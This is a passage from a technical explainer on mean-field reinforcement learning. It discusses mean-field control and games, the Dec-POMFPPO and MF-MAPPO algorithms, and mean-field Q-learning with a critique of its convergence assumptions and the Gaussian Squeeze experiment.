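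The agents may be able to carry out the solution without knowing the distribution, even though the planner needs it to find the solution. Without common noise, $T$ is deterministic, so a planner who knows the starting distribution and the model can compute every later distribution in advance, along with the policy to use at each step. Each robot then needs to know only its own state and the current time step. With common noise, the distribution can differ from the prediction, so someone has to observe it to choose the right policy.

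### Mean-field games: one agent against the crowd

If agents pursue their own interests, no planner chooses for them, and the target is a Nash equilibrium. The infinite population makes this problem simpler in a different way. One agent among infinitely many cannot change the distribution, so it can treat the whole sequence $\mu = (\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots)$ as given. What remains is an ordinary decision problem for one representative agent:

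$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s, a, \mu_t) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)\, V_{t+1}(s') \,\Big].$$

Here the state and action are those of a single agent. The distribution only sets the rewards and transition probabilities at each time step, much as a traffic forecast would for a driver planning a trip.

But the forecast has to come true. If every agent responds to the sequence $\mu$, their combined behaviour generates a sequence of distributions, and in equilibrium this must be $\mu$ again. Write $\text{BR}(\mu)$ for the set of best responses to $\mu$, and $\Psi(\pi)$ for the sequence that results when everyone follows $\pi$. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ that satisfies the fixed-point condition

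$$\pi^* \in \text{BR}(\Psi(\pi^*)).$$

Huang and colleagues called this the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Each agent responds optimally to the population's "mass effect", which the agents together produce.

The condition suggests a training procedure, which Garrido-Merchán describes as solve, roll out and repeat. The procedure starts with a guess at the distributions, trains one agent against them, has the whole population follow the trained policy, and records the resulting distributions as the next guess. While the guess is fixed, the agent learns in an environment that no other learner is changing. But non-stationarity returns with each new guess, and the procedure can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

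In the two-road example, a selfish driver takes the narrow road whenever $m$ is below 1. The only consistent outcome is that everyone takes it and has a travel time of 1, a third more than the average of 0.75 under the planner. A driver who moved to the wide road would gain nothing but would make the narrow road faster for everybody else, a benefit that only the planner takes into account.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium. A driver who always takes the narrow road instead of tossing the coin cuts their average travel time from 0.75 to 0.5, so the exploitability of the planner's policy is 0.25.

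Control and games differ especially sharply when all agents share one reward that depends only on the distribution, as in the robots' alignment task. In an infinite population, the $2/N$ effect of a single agent's choice on an average reward shrinks to zero, and turning one robot does not change the average heading. Any policy is then a best response to any distribution, so every policy is an equilibrium, including one that points the robots in all directions. The game formulation gives no guidance in such tasks, so control is the formulation to use.

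Some problems combine the two. Carmona and Laurière mention mean-field type games, in which several planners compete and each accounts for how its own policy changes the distributions. Rival delivery firms with large fleets would be an example.

### What 200 agents cost before and after

The saving is easy to calculate for 200 agents with five states and three actions each.

| What the planner keeps track of | Possible states | Possible actions |
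|---|---|---|
| Every agent separately | $5^{200}$, about $10^{140}$ | $3^{200}$, about $3 \times 10^{95}$ |
| How many agents are in each state | about 70 million | about $5 \times 10^{14}$ with 40 agents in each state |
| The mean field | 4 continuous numbers | 10 continuous numbers |

Exchangeability accounts for the drop from $10^{140}$ states to 70 million, which is the number of ways to divide 200 identical agents among five states:

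$$\binom{204}{4} = 70{,}058{,}751.$$

This step is exact. An action in the same row of the table specifies how many agents in each state take each of the three actions.

The infinite limit then replaces the counts with fractions. The five fractions add up to 1, so only four are free. A policy has three probabilities in each of the five states, and each set of three adds up to 1, so it has two free numbers per state and ten in all. With 200,000 agents, the number of possible sets of counts would rise from 70 million to about $7 \times 10^{19}$, but the mean field would still have four free numbers and the policy ten.

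Simulation can also take less computation. Carmona and Laurière note that computing every pairwise interaction among $N$ agents takes a number of operations proportional to $N^2$ at each step. If the interactions depend only on a few population averages, the number is proportional to $N$. For 200 agents, this reduces the operations per step from roughly 40,000 to a small multiple of 200.

However, the planner's states and actions become continuous, so a table can't list all the possible distributions and policies. One remedy is to round every fraction and probability, for example to a multiple of 0.1. That leaves 1,001 distributions and about 1.25 billion policies, so a table of $Q(\mu, \pi)$ still needs more than a trillion entries. Allowing only deterministic lower-level policies cuts the number of policies to $3^5 = 243$, but it also rules out solutions like the coin toss on the two roads.

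The difficulty also grows quickly with the number of states an individual agent can be in. The distribution of robots across 100 warehouse zones has 99 free numbers, and even if the share in each zone is rounded to a multiple of 0.1, there are about $4 \times 10^{13}$ possible distributions. If each robot's position is continuous, the distribution has infinitely many dimensions. The reduction best suits large populations of simple agents, because it removes the dependence on the number of agents but not on the complexity of each one.

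Cui describes two main ways to solve the planner's problem, rounding and policy-based reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods suit continuous actions because they adjust a policy gradually, without comparing every possible action. They still have to learn how to respond to a high-dimensional distribution.

A mean-field game avoids most of this computation. Given a sequence of distributions, the representative agent only has to choose among three actions in five states at each time step, so a small table is enough. But this problem has to be solved again for each new guess at the distributions, so the total computation depends on how many guesses it takes to find a sequence that the agents' behavior reproduces.

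## How does showing the learner the population distribution steady its training?

The planner in mean-field control needs the distribution of the whole population, but a warehouse robot may see only the few robots around it. Mean-field guidance gives the distribution to the learning algorithm during training and produces rules that the robots can follow without seeing it. Cui, Hauck and colleagues developed an algorithm of this kind in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (2023) and trained it on swarms of 200 simulated agents. They described the training as "relatively stable" and attributed this both to the guidance and to reducing the problem to a single learner.

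### From a half-blind swarm to a single learner

In this model, an agent in state $s$ receives an observation $o$, which can depend on $s$ and on the distribution $\mu$. It chooses an action $a$ using a policy $\pi_t(a \mid o)$ that all agents share. The agents have no memory, and all receive the same reward $r(\mu)$. In the alignment task, for example, a robot might observe only its neighbours' headings relative to its own.

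Partial observation makes team problems hard because each agent must act without knowing what the others have seen. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Cui and colleagues avoid this growth for exchangeable agents by simplifying the problem in three steps.

In the limit of infinitely many agents, the next population distribution is a fixed function $T(\mu_t, \pi_t)$, which also averages over what the agents in each state observe. With finitely many states and actions, the distribution of a real swarm of $N$ agents at any time differs from this prediction by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. A policy that is optimal in the infinite problem is therefore nearly optimal for a large swarm.

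The agents' policy can then depend on the population distribution $\mu$. This brings no advantage in the infinite problem, because the distribution at each time is predictable and the policy can depend on the time step instead.

In the last step, an upper-level policy controls all the agents. This is again the planner's decision problem on distributions, still with only one learner. The planner has fewer options, though, because the lower-level policy can use only what an agent observes.

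### The training loop

The resulting algorithm is Dec-POMFPPO, short for decentralised partially observable mean-field PPO. It needs no formula for $T$, because it trains on an ordinary simulator with a finite swarm. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The simulator supplies the empirical distribution of the agents.
2. The upper-level policy, a neural network, receives this distribution and draws a list of numbers $\xi$ that defines a lower-level policy.
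3. Each agent applies the lower-level policy to its own observation and draws its own action.
4. The simulator moves the agents and returns one reward and the new distribution.
5. The algorithm stores one record, containing the old distribution, $\xi$, the reward and the new distribution.

After 4,000 steps, PPO updates the network from these records, treating them as the experience of a single agent whose state is $\mu$ and whose action is $\xi$. The critic also takes only the distribution as input.

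The distribution and the lower-level policy both have to be described by a manageable list of numbers. For the distribution, Cui and colleagues place reference points in the space and measure how crowded the area around each one is. An agent at distance $d$ from a point $x_b$ contributes to it with a weight of $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the numbers change gradually as agents move. A simpler method is to divide the space into boxes and count the agents in each, but those counts jump whenever an agent crosses a border.

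The lower-level policy uses the same method. In the alignment task, an agent can turn left, turn right or keep its heading. $\xi$ sets the probabilities of these three actions at 25 reference observations, so the upper-level policy chooses 75 numbers at each step. An agent whose observation lies between reference observations blends the probabilities of the nearest ones.

### Learning from 200 agents instead of infinitely many

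The theory describes an infinite population, but the data come from 200 agents, so it is not obvious that the algorithm follows the right gradient. For the infinite population, the gradient of the upper-level policy $\hat\pi_\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(\mu, \xi)\; \nabla_\theta \log \hat\pi_\theta(\xi \mid \mu) \,\big],$$

where $Q(\mu, \xi)$ is the expected return after choosing $\xi$ at distribution $\mu$. Training on a finite swarm changes this expression in two places. The learner encounters the fluctuating empirical distributions instead of the smooth sequence $\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots$, and the return that follows each choice is that of the finite swarm.

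Cui and colleagues prove that the combined error goes to zero as $N$ grows. The proof requires the agents' movements, their observations, the reward and the upper-level policy to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs change at most in proportion to a change in their inputs. Small fluctuations in the distribution then cause only small errors in $Q$ and in the gradient of $\log \hat\pi_\theta$, and the fluctuations shrink as $N$ grows because of the law of large numbers.

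The theorem covers the average gradient and does not limit how much estimates from single batches vary. It also gives no rate, so a practitioner cannot use it to work out how large the error is with 200 agents. It does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy, and known convergence proofs for similar methods assume finitely many states and actions, whereas $\mu$ and $\xi$ are continuous. The algorithm also uses PPO's clipped updates instead of the plain gradient in the theorem.

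### Taking the distribution away again

After training, the robots can store a precomputed list of lower-level policies, one for each time step, and need no central controller. But this works only if the upper-level policy is deterministic.

Cui and colleagues show why with a swarm of 200 robots that has to gather at either A or B. Suppose the upper-level policy tosses a coin and sends everyone to A or everyone to B. This works during training, when a central controller makes all the robots follow the same toss. Without the controller, each robot can only choose separately, going to A with probability one half. About 100 robots end up in each place, and the swarm fails to gather.

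Always choosing A would avoid the problem without any drawback. Cui and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal upper-level policy exists whenever the agents have finitely many actions and the continuity conditions hold. The lower-level policy may still have to be random, as in the two-road example.

PPO explores by sampling $\xi$ at random, so the upper-level policy must stay random while it learns. The randomness often shrinks as training converges, and the designer can then use the average $\xi$ for each distribution. If the policy is still very random at that point, the average may perform quite differently from the sampled values that produced the rewards during training.

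In one alignment test, removing the distribution made little difference. Agents with a precomputed list of policies did about as well as agents whose policy still responded to the current distribution. Cui and colleagues then reused the first lower-level policy at every time step, and the swarm still aligned, even from starting positions not used in training. It aligned less efficiently from some of these positions. Agents that began bunched together and roughly aligned first lost their alignment and then had to regain it.

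### Why one learner is steadier

In the earlier example, where $N$ agents each choose $+1$ or $-1$ and all receive the average choice as their reward, a single agent's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.2 with 100 agents to 0.02 with 10,000.

An upper-level policy can instead draw one probability $p$ of choosing $+1$, which all the agents use. If $p$ varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average reward varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 as a result. The agents' own random choices still add noise of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 with 100 agents and 0.01 with 10,000. The variation caused by $p$ is therefore 2 times this noise with 100 agents and 20 times with 10,000, so adding agents makes the learner's task easier.

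The learner makes one decision and receives one reward per time step, so it does not have to work out which agent deserves the credit. The learning problem is also stationary, as it is for any planner.

This is a big improvement on agents that each have their own parameters, but not necessarily on agents that share one network. The upper-level learner still has the noise from its own exploration. If $m$ is the mean of $p$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the gradient estimate for $m$ is $R\,(p-m)/\sigma^2$. At $m = 0.5$ it has a mean of 2 and a variance of about

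$$8 + \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 3.0 for 100 agents and approaches 2.8 as the population grows. Plain parameter sharing gave the same mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The two methods learn in much the same way. The population's average choice varies from step to step, and the learner reinforces the variations that increase reward. This variation comes from a central draw in the first method and from the chance results of $N$ separate draws in plain parameter sharing.

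A central draw helps when something besides the agents disturbs the reward. With 10,000 agents making separate choices, the population's average moves by only about 0.01, which a disturbance can easily hide. If a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects the reward at every step, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate rises to about 20 with parameter sharing, but only to 3.0 with the central draw. With 200 agents, the gap is much smaller (4.0 versus 3.1). On this calculation, guided training should be clearly steadier than parameter sharing only in very large or very noisy systems.

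### What the central decision costs

The lower-level policy in the example above has one parameter. In the alignment task it has 75, and the upper-level policy varies them all at once, so the learner has to work out from a single reward which changes helped. It no longer has to divide credit among agents, but it does have to divide credit among the policy's parameters. The difficulty therefore depends on the size of the policy instead of the size of the population.

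On the gathering task, Cui and colleagues compared their reference points with a version that divides the space into boxes, in two to five dimensions. Five boxes per dimension make 25 boxes in two dimensions and 3,125 in five. The boxes worked better in two and three dimensions because they gave finer control over the agents. In higher dimensions, the box version eventually stopped learning, which Cui and colleagues attribute to noisier gradients from the very large action space. The version with reference points, which placed them only along the axes, was still learning in five dimensions. An attempt to make $\xi$ the weights of a whole neural network also failed because there were too many numbers to choose.

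Dec-POMFPPO also gets fewer training examples from the same simulation. A batch of 4,000 steps with 200 agents contains 800,000 individual actions. Independent learners with a shared network can use each action as a sample, whereas Dec-POMFPPO has only 4,000 decisions to learn from. The difference in useful information is less than 200-fold, because both methods receive only 4,000 rewards, and samples that share a reward also share its noise.

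Fewer samples also mean less computation. With 50 agents in the two-dimensional gathering task, a training step took 5.6 seconds with Dec-POMFPPO and 147 seconds with IPPO. This is probably because IPPO processes every agent's observation and action separately, while Dec-POMFPPO's upper-level network makes one decision for the whole swarm.

### Gathering, flocking and synchronising

Cui and colleagues trained Dec-POMFPPO on six problems with 200 agents, running each three times. In the gathering problem, agents move around a square with sides of length 2. They sense their own position with an error of about 0.2 in each direction and can move at most 0.1 per step, with some random drift. The reward is the negative of the average distance between agents, minus a small penalty for moving.

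Four of the problems use a version of the 1995 Vicsek model of flocking. Agents travel at constant speed, observe the relative headings of others within a distance of 0.25, and can turn by up to about 11 degrees per step. The reward is the negative of the average angle between an agent's heading and the group's, minus a small penalty for turning. Each problem puts the agents on a different surface. On a torus, an agent that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one. The Möbius strip, projective plane and Klein bottle also join edges, but with a twist that mirrors the agent's direction as it crosses.

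The sixth problem comes from the Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators, such as groups of nerve cells, synchronize. Here it is the flocking problem on a torus, except that the agents can turn but not move.

The flocks learned to align on all four surfaces. The length of the average heading arrow, which is 1 for perfect alignment, was above 0.9 on each surface and close to 0.99 on the torus. On the twisted surfaces, agents tended to avoid directions that would take them across a twist. When Cui and colleagues reversed the reward to favour disagreement, the length fell to about 0.01, so the alignment depended on the reward.

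The evidence that training was stable is the reward curves, which include a band for the standard deviation over the three runs. Three runs are too few to measure this spread well. If the returns are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

The Kuramoto problem was also less steady than the others. Cui and colleagues report "instability during training" and weaker final alignment. They suggest that movement helps a flock align over time, and that agents which see mostly the same neighbours may align only in local clusters. If 200 agents were spread evenly over the torus, each would have about ten others in view, and in this problem those ten never change. Which agents are neighbours therefore matters throughout the episode, and the distribution leaves out much of that information.

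### Is guidance the reason?

Cui and colleagues also trained IPPO and MAPPO on the gathering problem and on the flocking and Kuramoto problems on the torus, with the same settings and again with 200 agents. Dec-POMFPPO was only "usually on par" with these two methods, although neither uses an upper-level policy that receives the distribution, so good returns in these tasks did not require guidance. They did not measure whether the guided curves were steadier than the unguided ones.

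The tasks may have made unguided learning easy. In the flocking problem, every agent observes the combined heading of its neighbours, whichever algorithm trains it, so IPPO's agents already had a local population statistic. If they also shared one network, as is usual with so many agents, the calculation above would predict little difference in gradient noise at this population size.

One experiment isolates the effect of the distribution as an input. Cui and colleagues trained PPO on the flocking problem on the torus without any observations, so it had to choose lower-level policies without knowing the distribution. It learned nothing useful, even though the swarm could have aligned by reusing one fixed lower-level policy, which does not require knowing the distribution. Observing the distribution therefore helped the learner find a solution that works without it.

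Showing the learner the distribution probably steadies training because the learner needs it to evaluate its own decisions. Rewards are low while the flock is disordered and high once it has aligned. A critic that receives the distribution can compare each return with what is normal at that stage. Without it, a good policy tried in a disordered flock may look worse than a poor one tried in an aligned flock. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because in PPO without observations neither the critic nor the upper-level policy receives the distribution. Giving it to only one of them would show which needs it.

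The result also comes from a single task, and Cui and colleagues show only the agents' final behaviour, with no training curves. A central learner that chooses one policy for everyone seems to need the distribution, but independent learners managed the same task without it. This is not enough to show that the distribution steadies training in general.

Cui later described mean-field control as performing "comparable or superior" to leading multi-agent methods across several settings. *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control* (2023) reports that guided training outperformed unguided multi-agent reinforcement learning on robot swarms. That approach needed a separate collision-avoidance system because the mean-field model assumes that any two agents affect each other only weakly.

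### Guidance for two rival teams

When two large teams compete, neither can predict the population distributions in advance, because they depend on the opponent's strategy. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions and Online Opponent Modeling* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) adapts MAPPO to this case. In the resulting algorithm, MF-MAPPO, every agent receives its own state and both teams' distributions during both training and use.

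In MF-MAPPO, each team has one actor network, which every agent uses to choose its own action. Dec-POMFPPO instead has an upper-level policy that draws one rule for everyone. Jeloka and colleagues let agents choose individually because a central decision has to specify what agents should do in every state, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. These individual choices provide many samples per step, but the learner again must work out from a shared reward which actions were good.

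Each team's critic receives only the two distributions, so its size does not depend on the number of agents. If all teammates follow the same policy and share a reward that depends only on the distributions, the distributions contain everything that affects the team's future reward, so knowing which agent is where would not change the critic's prediction of that reward.

As with Dec-POMFPPO, the average gradient from finite teams approaches that of the infinite game as both teams grow. A team's best shared policy also scores within order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the best score the team can guarantee itself, where $N$ is the size of the smaller team. This holds even if the opponents all use different policies.

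Agents that cannot observe the opposing team's distribution can estimate it together. Each agent sees the opponents in its own cell of the grid, averages its estimate with those of its neighbours, and then restores the entries it knows to be correct. The estimation error shrinks exponentially with the number of communication rounds. To keep small errors from causing large changes in behaviour, Jeloka and colleagues penalise policies that react sharply to the distribution during training. With 20 rounds of communication, the stronger of two penalties cut the error in total reward from 2.1% to 0.03%, but with five or ten rounds it made the error slightly larger.

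The first test was a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 agents per team. At each step an agent can stay where it is or move from rock to paper, paper to scissors, or scissors to rock. Blue starts entirely at rock and Red entirely at paper, and a team scores according to how its distribution fares against the other's. If Blue moves a fraction $x$ of its agents and Red a fraction $y$, Blue's score after the first move is

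$$x + 2y - 3xy - 1.$$

Red can hold this to $-1/3$ by choosing $y = 1/3$, whatever Blue does. From the second move on, both teams can spread evenly over the three positions and score zero, so the value of the game is $-1/3$.

MF-MAPPO averaged −0.331, and the three other versions of PPO that Jeloka and colleagues tested scored between −0.342 and −0.313. The critics in those three versions receive at least the team's own distribution. All four methods reached the equilibrium, so this test shows little difference between them.

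The second test was a battle on a 4-by-4 grid with 100 agents per team. Blue agents try to reach a target that Red agents guard. An agent risks being knocked out wherever the other team has a larger share of its forces. If Red's share in a cell is five percentage points larger than Blue's, each Blue agent there has a 75% chance of being knocked out. Agents therefore benefit from joining a large group, but they can only judge where the large groups are if they know the distributions. In one example on a similar map, two halves of the Blue team merged before meeting Red, and all the Blue agents reached the target.

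The table shows Blue's average score, which is roughly the percentage of Blue agents that reached the target. A higher score is better for Blue and worse for Red.

| Red's training method | Blue: MF-IPPO | Blue: MAPPO-PS | Blue: MAPPO-CC | Blue: MF-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-IPPO | 61.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 86.3 |
| MAPPO-PS | 55.8 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 86.2 |
| MAPPO-CC | 51.6 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 82.6 |
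| DDPG-MFTG | 65.3 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 86.0 |
| MF-MAPPO | 36.1 | 54.4 | 62.0 | 76.3 |

In the table, MF-MAPPO was the best method for Blue against every Red team and for Red against every Blue team. But this comparison cannot show the benefit of guiding learning with the distribution, because every method trained with one. MAPPO-PS's critic receives the same two distributions as MF-MAPPO's, plus the agent's own state, which should be redundant. MF-MAPPO may have beaten MAPPO-PS because it leaves out this extra input. That would fit the StarCraft results of Yu and colleagues, whose best critic also left out redundant information. Each score is a single average, reported without the spread over training runs, so it is unclear how reliable the differences are.

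DDPG-MFTG, an earlier method for rival teams, did much worse than MF-MAPPO in both tests. Its Blue team scored zero against every opponent in the battle. In the rock-paper-scissors game, DDPG-MFTG averaged 3.77 instead of −0.33. It trained for 61 hours, while MF-MAPPO took a little over two. Yet DDPG-MFTG also gives its learners the distribution, and like Dec-POMFPPO it has a central learner choose one policy for a whole team. Jeloka and colleagues blame its instability on the lack of clipping and regularisation, deterministic policies, and training with a model of an infinite population, but they did not test these causes separately. Each team also faced an opponent that was still learning, a source of non-stationarity that guidance does not remove.

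## What if every agent learns for itself but sees the average action of the others?

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) gives each of the $N$ agents one extra input, the average action of its neighbours. Each agent still learns for itself, unlike in mean-field control, where one planner chooses a rule for the whole population. The method was one of the first uses of mean-field ideas in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It has two versions, mean field Q-learning (MF-Q) and mean field actor-critic (MF-AC).

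### From a list of actions to an average

Like the critic of Lowe and colleagues, the method starts from a value function that depends on every agent's action. This function, $Q^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, is agent $j$'s expected return after the agents take those actions in state $s$. With 1,000 agents and ten possible actions each, a neural network would need almost 10,000 inputs just for the other agents' actions. Yang and colleagues reduce these to ten in two steps.

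They first assume that the value is an average over pairs of agents:

$$Q^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} Q^j(s, a^j, a^k),$$

where the sum runs over agent $j$'s $n$ neighbours. The neighbours can be the adjacent agents on a grid or the whole population.

The next step replaces each neighbour's action with the average. Write an action as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen position, so that the second of three actions is $(0, 1, 0)$. The average of these lists, $\bar a^j$, then gives the fraction of neighbours that chose each action. Each neighbour differs from it by some deviation $\delta^k = a^k - \bar a^j$, and a Taylor expansion gives

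$$Q^j(s, a^j, a^k) = Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j) + \nabla Q^j \cdot \delta^k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^k \cdot H^k \delta^k,$$

where $H^k$ is the matrix of second derivatives at a point between $\bar a^j$ and $a^k$. The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the first-order term cancels when the pairs are averaged:

$$Q^j(s, a^1, \dots, a^N) = Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \delta^k \cdot H^k \delta^k.$$

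MF-Q drops the last term. To bound it, Yang and colleagues assume that the gradient of $Q^j$ changes by at most $M$ times the change in the action. The squared length of a deviation is at most 2, so each term in the sum lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, and the total error lies between $-M$ and $M$.

A slightly longer calculation gives a tighter limit. The squared deviations average $1 - \sum_d (\bar a^j_d)^2$, where $\bar a^j_d$ is the fraction of neighbours choosing action $d$, so the error is at most

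$$\frac{M}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_d (\bar a^j_d)^2\Big).$$

This is zero when all the neighbours take the same action and $M/4$ when they split evenly between two actions. It depends on how varied the neighbours' actions are, but not on how many neighbours there are.

With a finite list of actions, the averaging step need not introduce any error. A pair's value matters only at the actions an agent can take, so the function can be linear between those points, with zero second derivatives. The average over pairs is then exactly $\sum_d \bar a^j_d\, Q^j(s, a^j, d)$. The restriction comes from splitting the value into pairs. If a robot needs two helpers to lift a crate, one helper adds no value and two add a lot, and no average over pairs can express this. A neural network that receives $\bar a^j$ can still learn this case, because it need not be linear in the average. It cannot learn anything that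 depends on which neighbours helped, so some tasks need a richer statistic.

### How the agents learn

After each step, MF-Q moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j) + \alpha\,\big[\, r^j + \gamma\, v^j(s') \,\big].$$

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with nine agents on a 3-by-3 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent points up or down, and its reward is the number of its four neighbours pointing the same way, minus 2. A table of values needs ten entries, for two actions and five possible averages, instead of the 32 needed to cover every combination of actions by the agent and its neighbours. If all four neighbours agree with the agent and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, an estimate of 0.82 rises to $0.82 + 0.1 \times (2 - 0.82)$, or about 0.94.

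Each agent needs the average action to choose its own, but the average depends on what the agents choose. Yang and colleagues therefore let agents respond to the average from the previous step. An agent picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and the new actions produce the next average. The delay seems to do little harm. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed it from a related method in *Bi-level Mean Field*, the score in a battle game changed by only 1.1%.

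MF-AC uses the same kind of value function as a critic and trains a separate policy network for the choice of action.

The extra input could in principle remove much of the cross-agent noise. In the earlier example with the average reward, the reward is no longer random for an agent that knows the average action of the others. But with 1,000 agents, the network still has to detect a difference of 0.002 between the agent's two choices. The minimum number of trials that Bagnell and Ng proved for shared rewards also still applies, because it holds even for a learner that knows every agent's action.

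### Why this is not an infinite-population limit

The derivation keeps $N$ finite, so the game still has $N$ agents and $N$ learners. The error bound is the same for four neighbours as for 4,000, whereas the error of a mean-field game solution shrinks as the population grows. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the mean-action method "a modelling choice rather than a limit theorem".

The quality of the approximation depends on whether an agent's reward and future depend on its neighbours mainly through their average action, so it can be poor with many agents and good with few. Each agent's environment also remains non-stationary under this method, because the average action changes as the others learn.

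### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that MF-Q's estimates converge with probability 1 to the Nash Q-values, which are the returns agents get when everyone plays a Nash equilibrium. The proof covers tables of values with finitely many states, not neural networks. They assume that rewards are bounded, that agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and that agents' policies become greedy as the temperature falls to zero.

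At every moment in training, the current estimates in each state define a one-step game, called a stage game. Yang and colleagues also make the much stronger assumption that the equilibrium of every stage game is either a global optimum, where all the agents get their highest possible payoff at once, or a saddle point. At a saddle point, no agent gains by changing its own policy, and none loses if the others change theirs.

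If all agents share one reward and one set of estimates, some joint action is best for everyone, so the assumption holds. It also holds in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because every equilibrium there is a saddle point. Many ordinary conflicts fit neither description. Suppose two robots meet at an aisle that only one can use at a time. The robot that goes first gets 2, the one that waits gets 1, and both get 0 if they both go or both wait. One robot going while the other waits is an equilibrium, but it is not a global optimum, because the waiting robot gets less than its maximum of 2. It is not a saddle point either, because the waiting robot would get less if the other robot also waited. The equilibrium in which both choose at random is also neither a global optimum nor a saddle point.

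The assumption also has to hold for the estimates that come up during training, which nobody can check in advance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and report that MF-Q converged in practice without it.

The proof also requires all global optima and saddle points of a stage game to have the same value. Global optima all share one value, as do saddle points, but the two values can differ. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is a global optimum worth 4 to each hunter, while hunting hare is a saddle point worth 3. The theorem would have to specify in advance which type the learners use.

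The proof also requires $\tau > K/2$ for the average action to settle at a single point, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $K$ measures how sharply the values change with the actions. But the theorem sends $\tau$ to zero, so unless $K$ shrinks as well, this part of the argument stops applying as the agents become greedy. At low temperatures, the average action can in fact settle at more than one point. If agents on a grid are rewarded for matching their neighbours and choose almost greedily, they can all end up pointing up or all pointing down, depending on chance.

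### Gaussian Squeeze

The best-known evidence that the average action helps in large populations comes from a task named Gaussian Squeeze. Each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, like a traffic controller deciding how many cars to send onto a shared road. If the numbers add up to $x$, the system scores

$$G(x) = x\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Yang and colleagues set the target $\mu$ to 400 and the width $\sigma$ to 200, and ran the task with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. They compared MF-Q and MF-AC with four other methods. One was independent Q-learning, with the same kind of shared network as MF-Q but without the average action. Two were variants of independent Q-learning that favour actions which have often led to high rewards. The last was an actor-critic whose critic receives every agent's action separately.

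With 100 agents, all six methods did well. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field methods found the best allocation and the other four did not learn at all. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to noise from the other agents' exploration.

But the target stayed at 400 as the number of agents grew, which also changed the task. An agent that picks at random chooses 4.5 on average.

| Agents | Average sum of random choices | Score at that sum |
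|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 423 |
| 500 | 2,250 | about $10^{-34}$ |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | about $10^{-179}$ |

The best possible score is also 423, at a sum of 445. 100 agents that choose at random average about 413, or 98% of the maximum, after allowing for random variation in the sum. The success of all six methods at this size is therefore weak evidence that any of them works well.

In the larger cases, agents that explore at random receive almost no reward. The sum has to fall to about 920 for them to score even 1 point. This is more than 20 standard deviations below the random average with 500 agents, and 39 with 1,000 agents. The independent learners may have failed because they had nothing to learn from, whatever the level of noise.

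The appendix does not resolve this problem, because it lists learning rates, batch sizes and the replay buffer size, but no change to the target, the width or the reward as $N$ grows. The published code does not resolve it either, because mlii's repository *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has scripts for the other two experiments but not for this one.

It is also unclear how the mean-field methods learned. An agent can roughly estimate the sum from the average action, but it can't learn that a lower sum would bring a higher reward until some agents have experienced one. The untrained networks may have happened to start the sum near its best value. The Q-learning methods took the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise, but the appendix does not give the rate. If 10% of 1,000 agents acted at random and the untrained network gave action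 0 the highest estimate for the rest, the sum would average 450, almost exactly the best value. If it gave action 1 the highest estimate instead, the sum would average about 1,350 and the reward would vanish again.

The noise explanation remains plausible. The score depends only on an agent's own number and the average of the others, so including that average as an input can account for all the variation the others cause. The actor-critic with every action as a separate input had the same information and still failed, perhaps because it had to learn from data that only the sum matters. But the number of agents and the distance from the target grew together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of a missing reward.

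A fairer test would scale the task with the population. If the target and the width were both $2N$, random play would earn about 40% of the best score for any number of agents, and a gap between methods that widened as the population grew would be much better evidence about noise. Later versions of the task do not provide this test. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a redesigned version with 8 and 50 agents, and *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) uses one with continuous actions and many time steps.

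### The Ising model

The second experiment has a known answer. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Yang and colleagues made each site of a 20-by-20 grid an agent with the reward

$$r^j = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k a^j a^k,$$

where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the interaction and the sum runs over the four nearest neighbours. They measured order by the difference between the numbers of up and down sites, divided by the total, and compared MF-Q with a standard physics simulation that knows the energy function.

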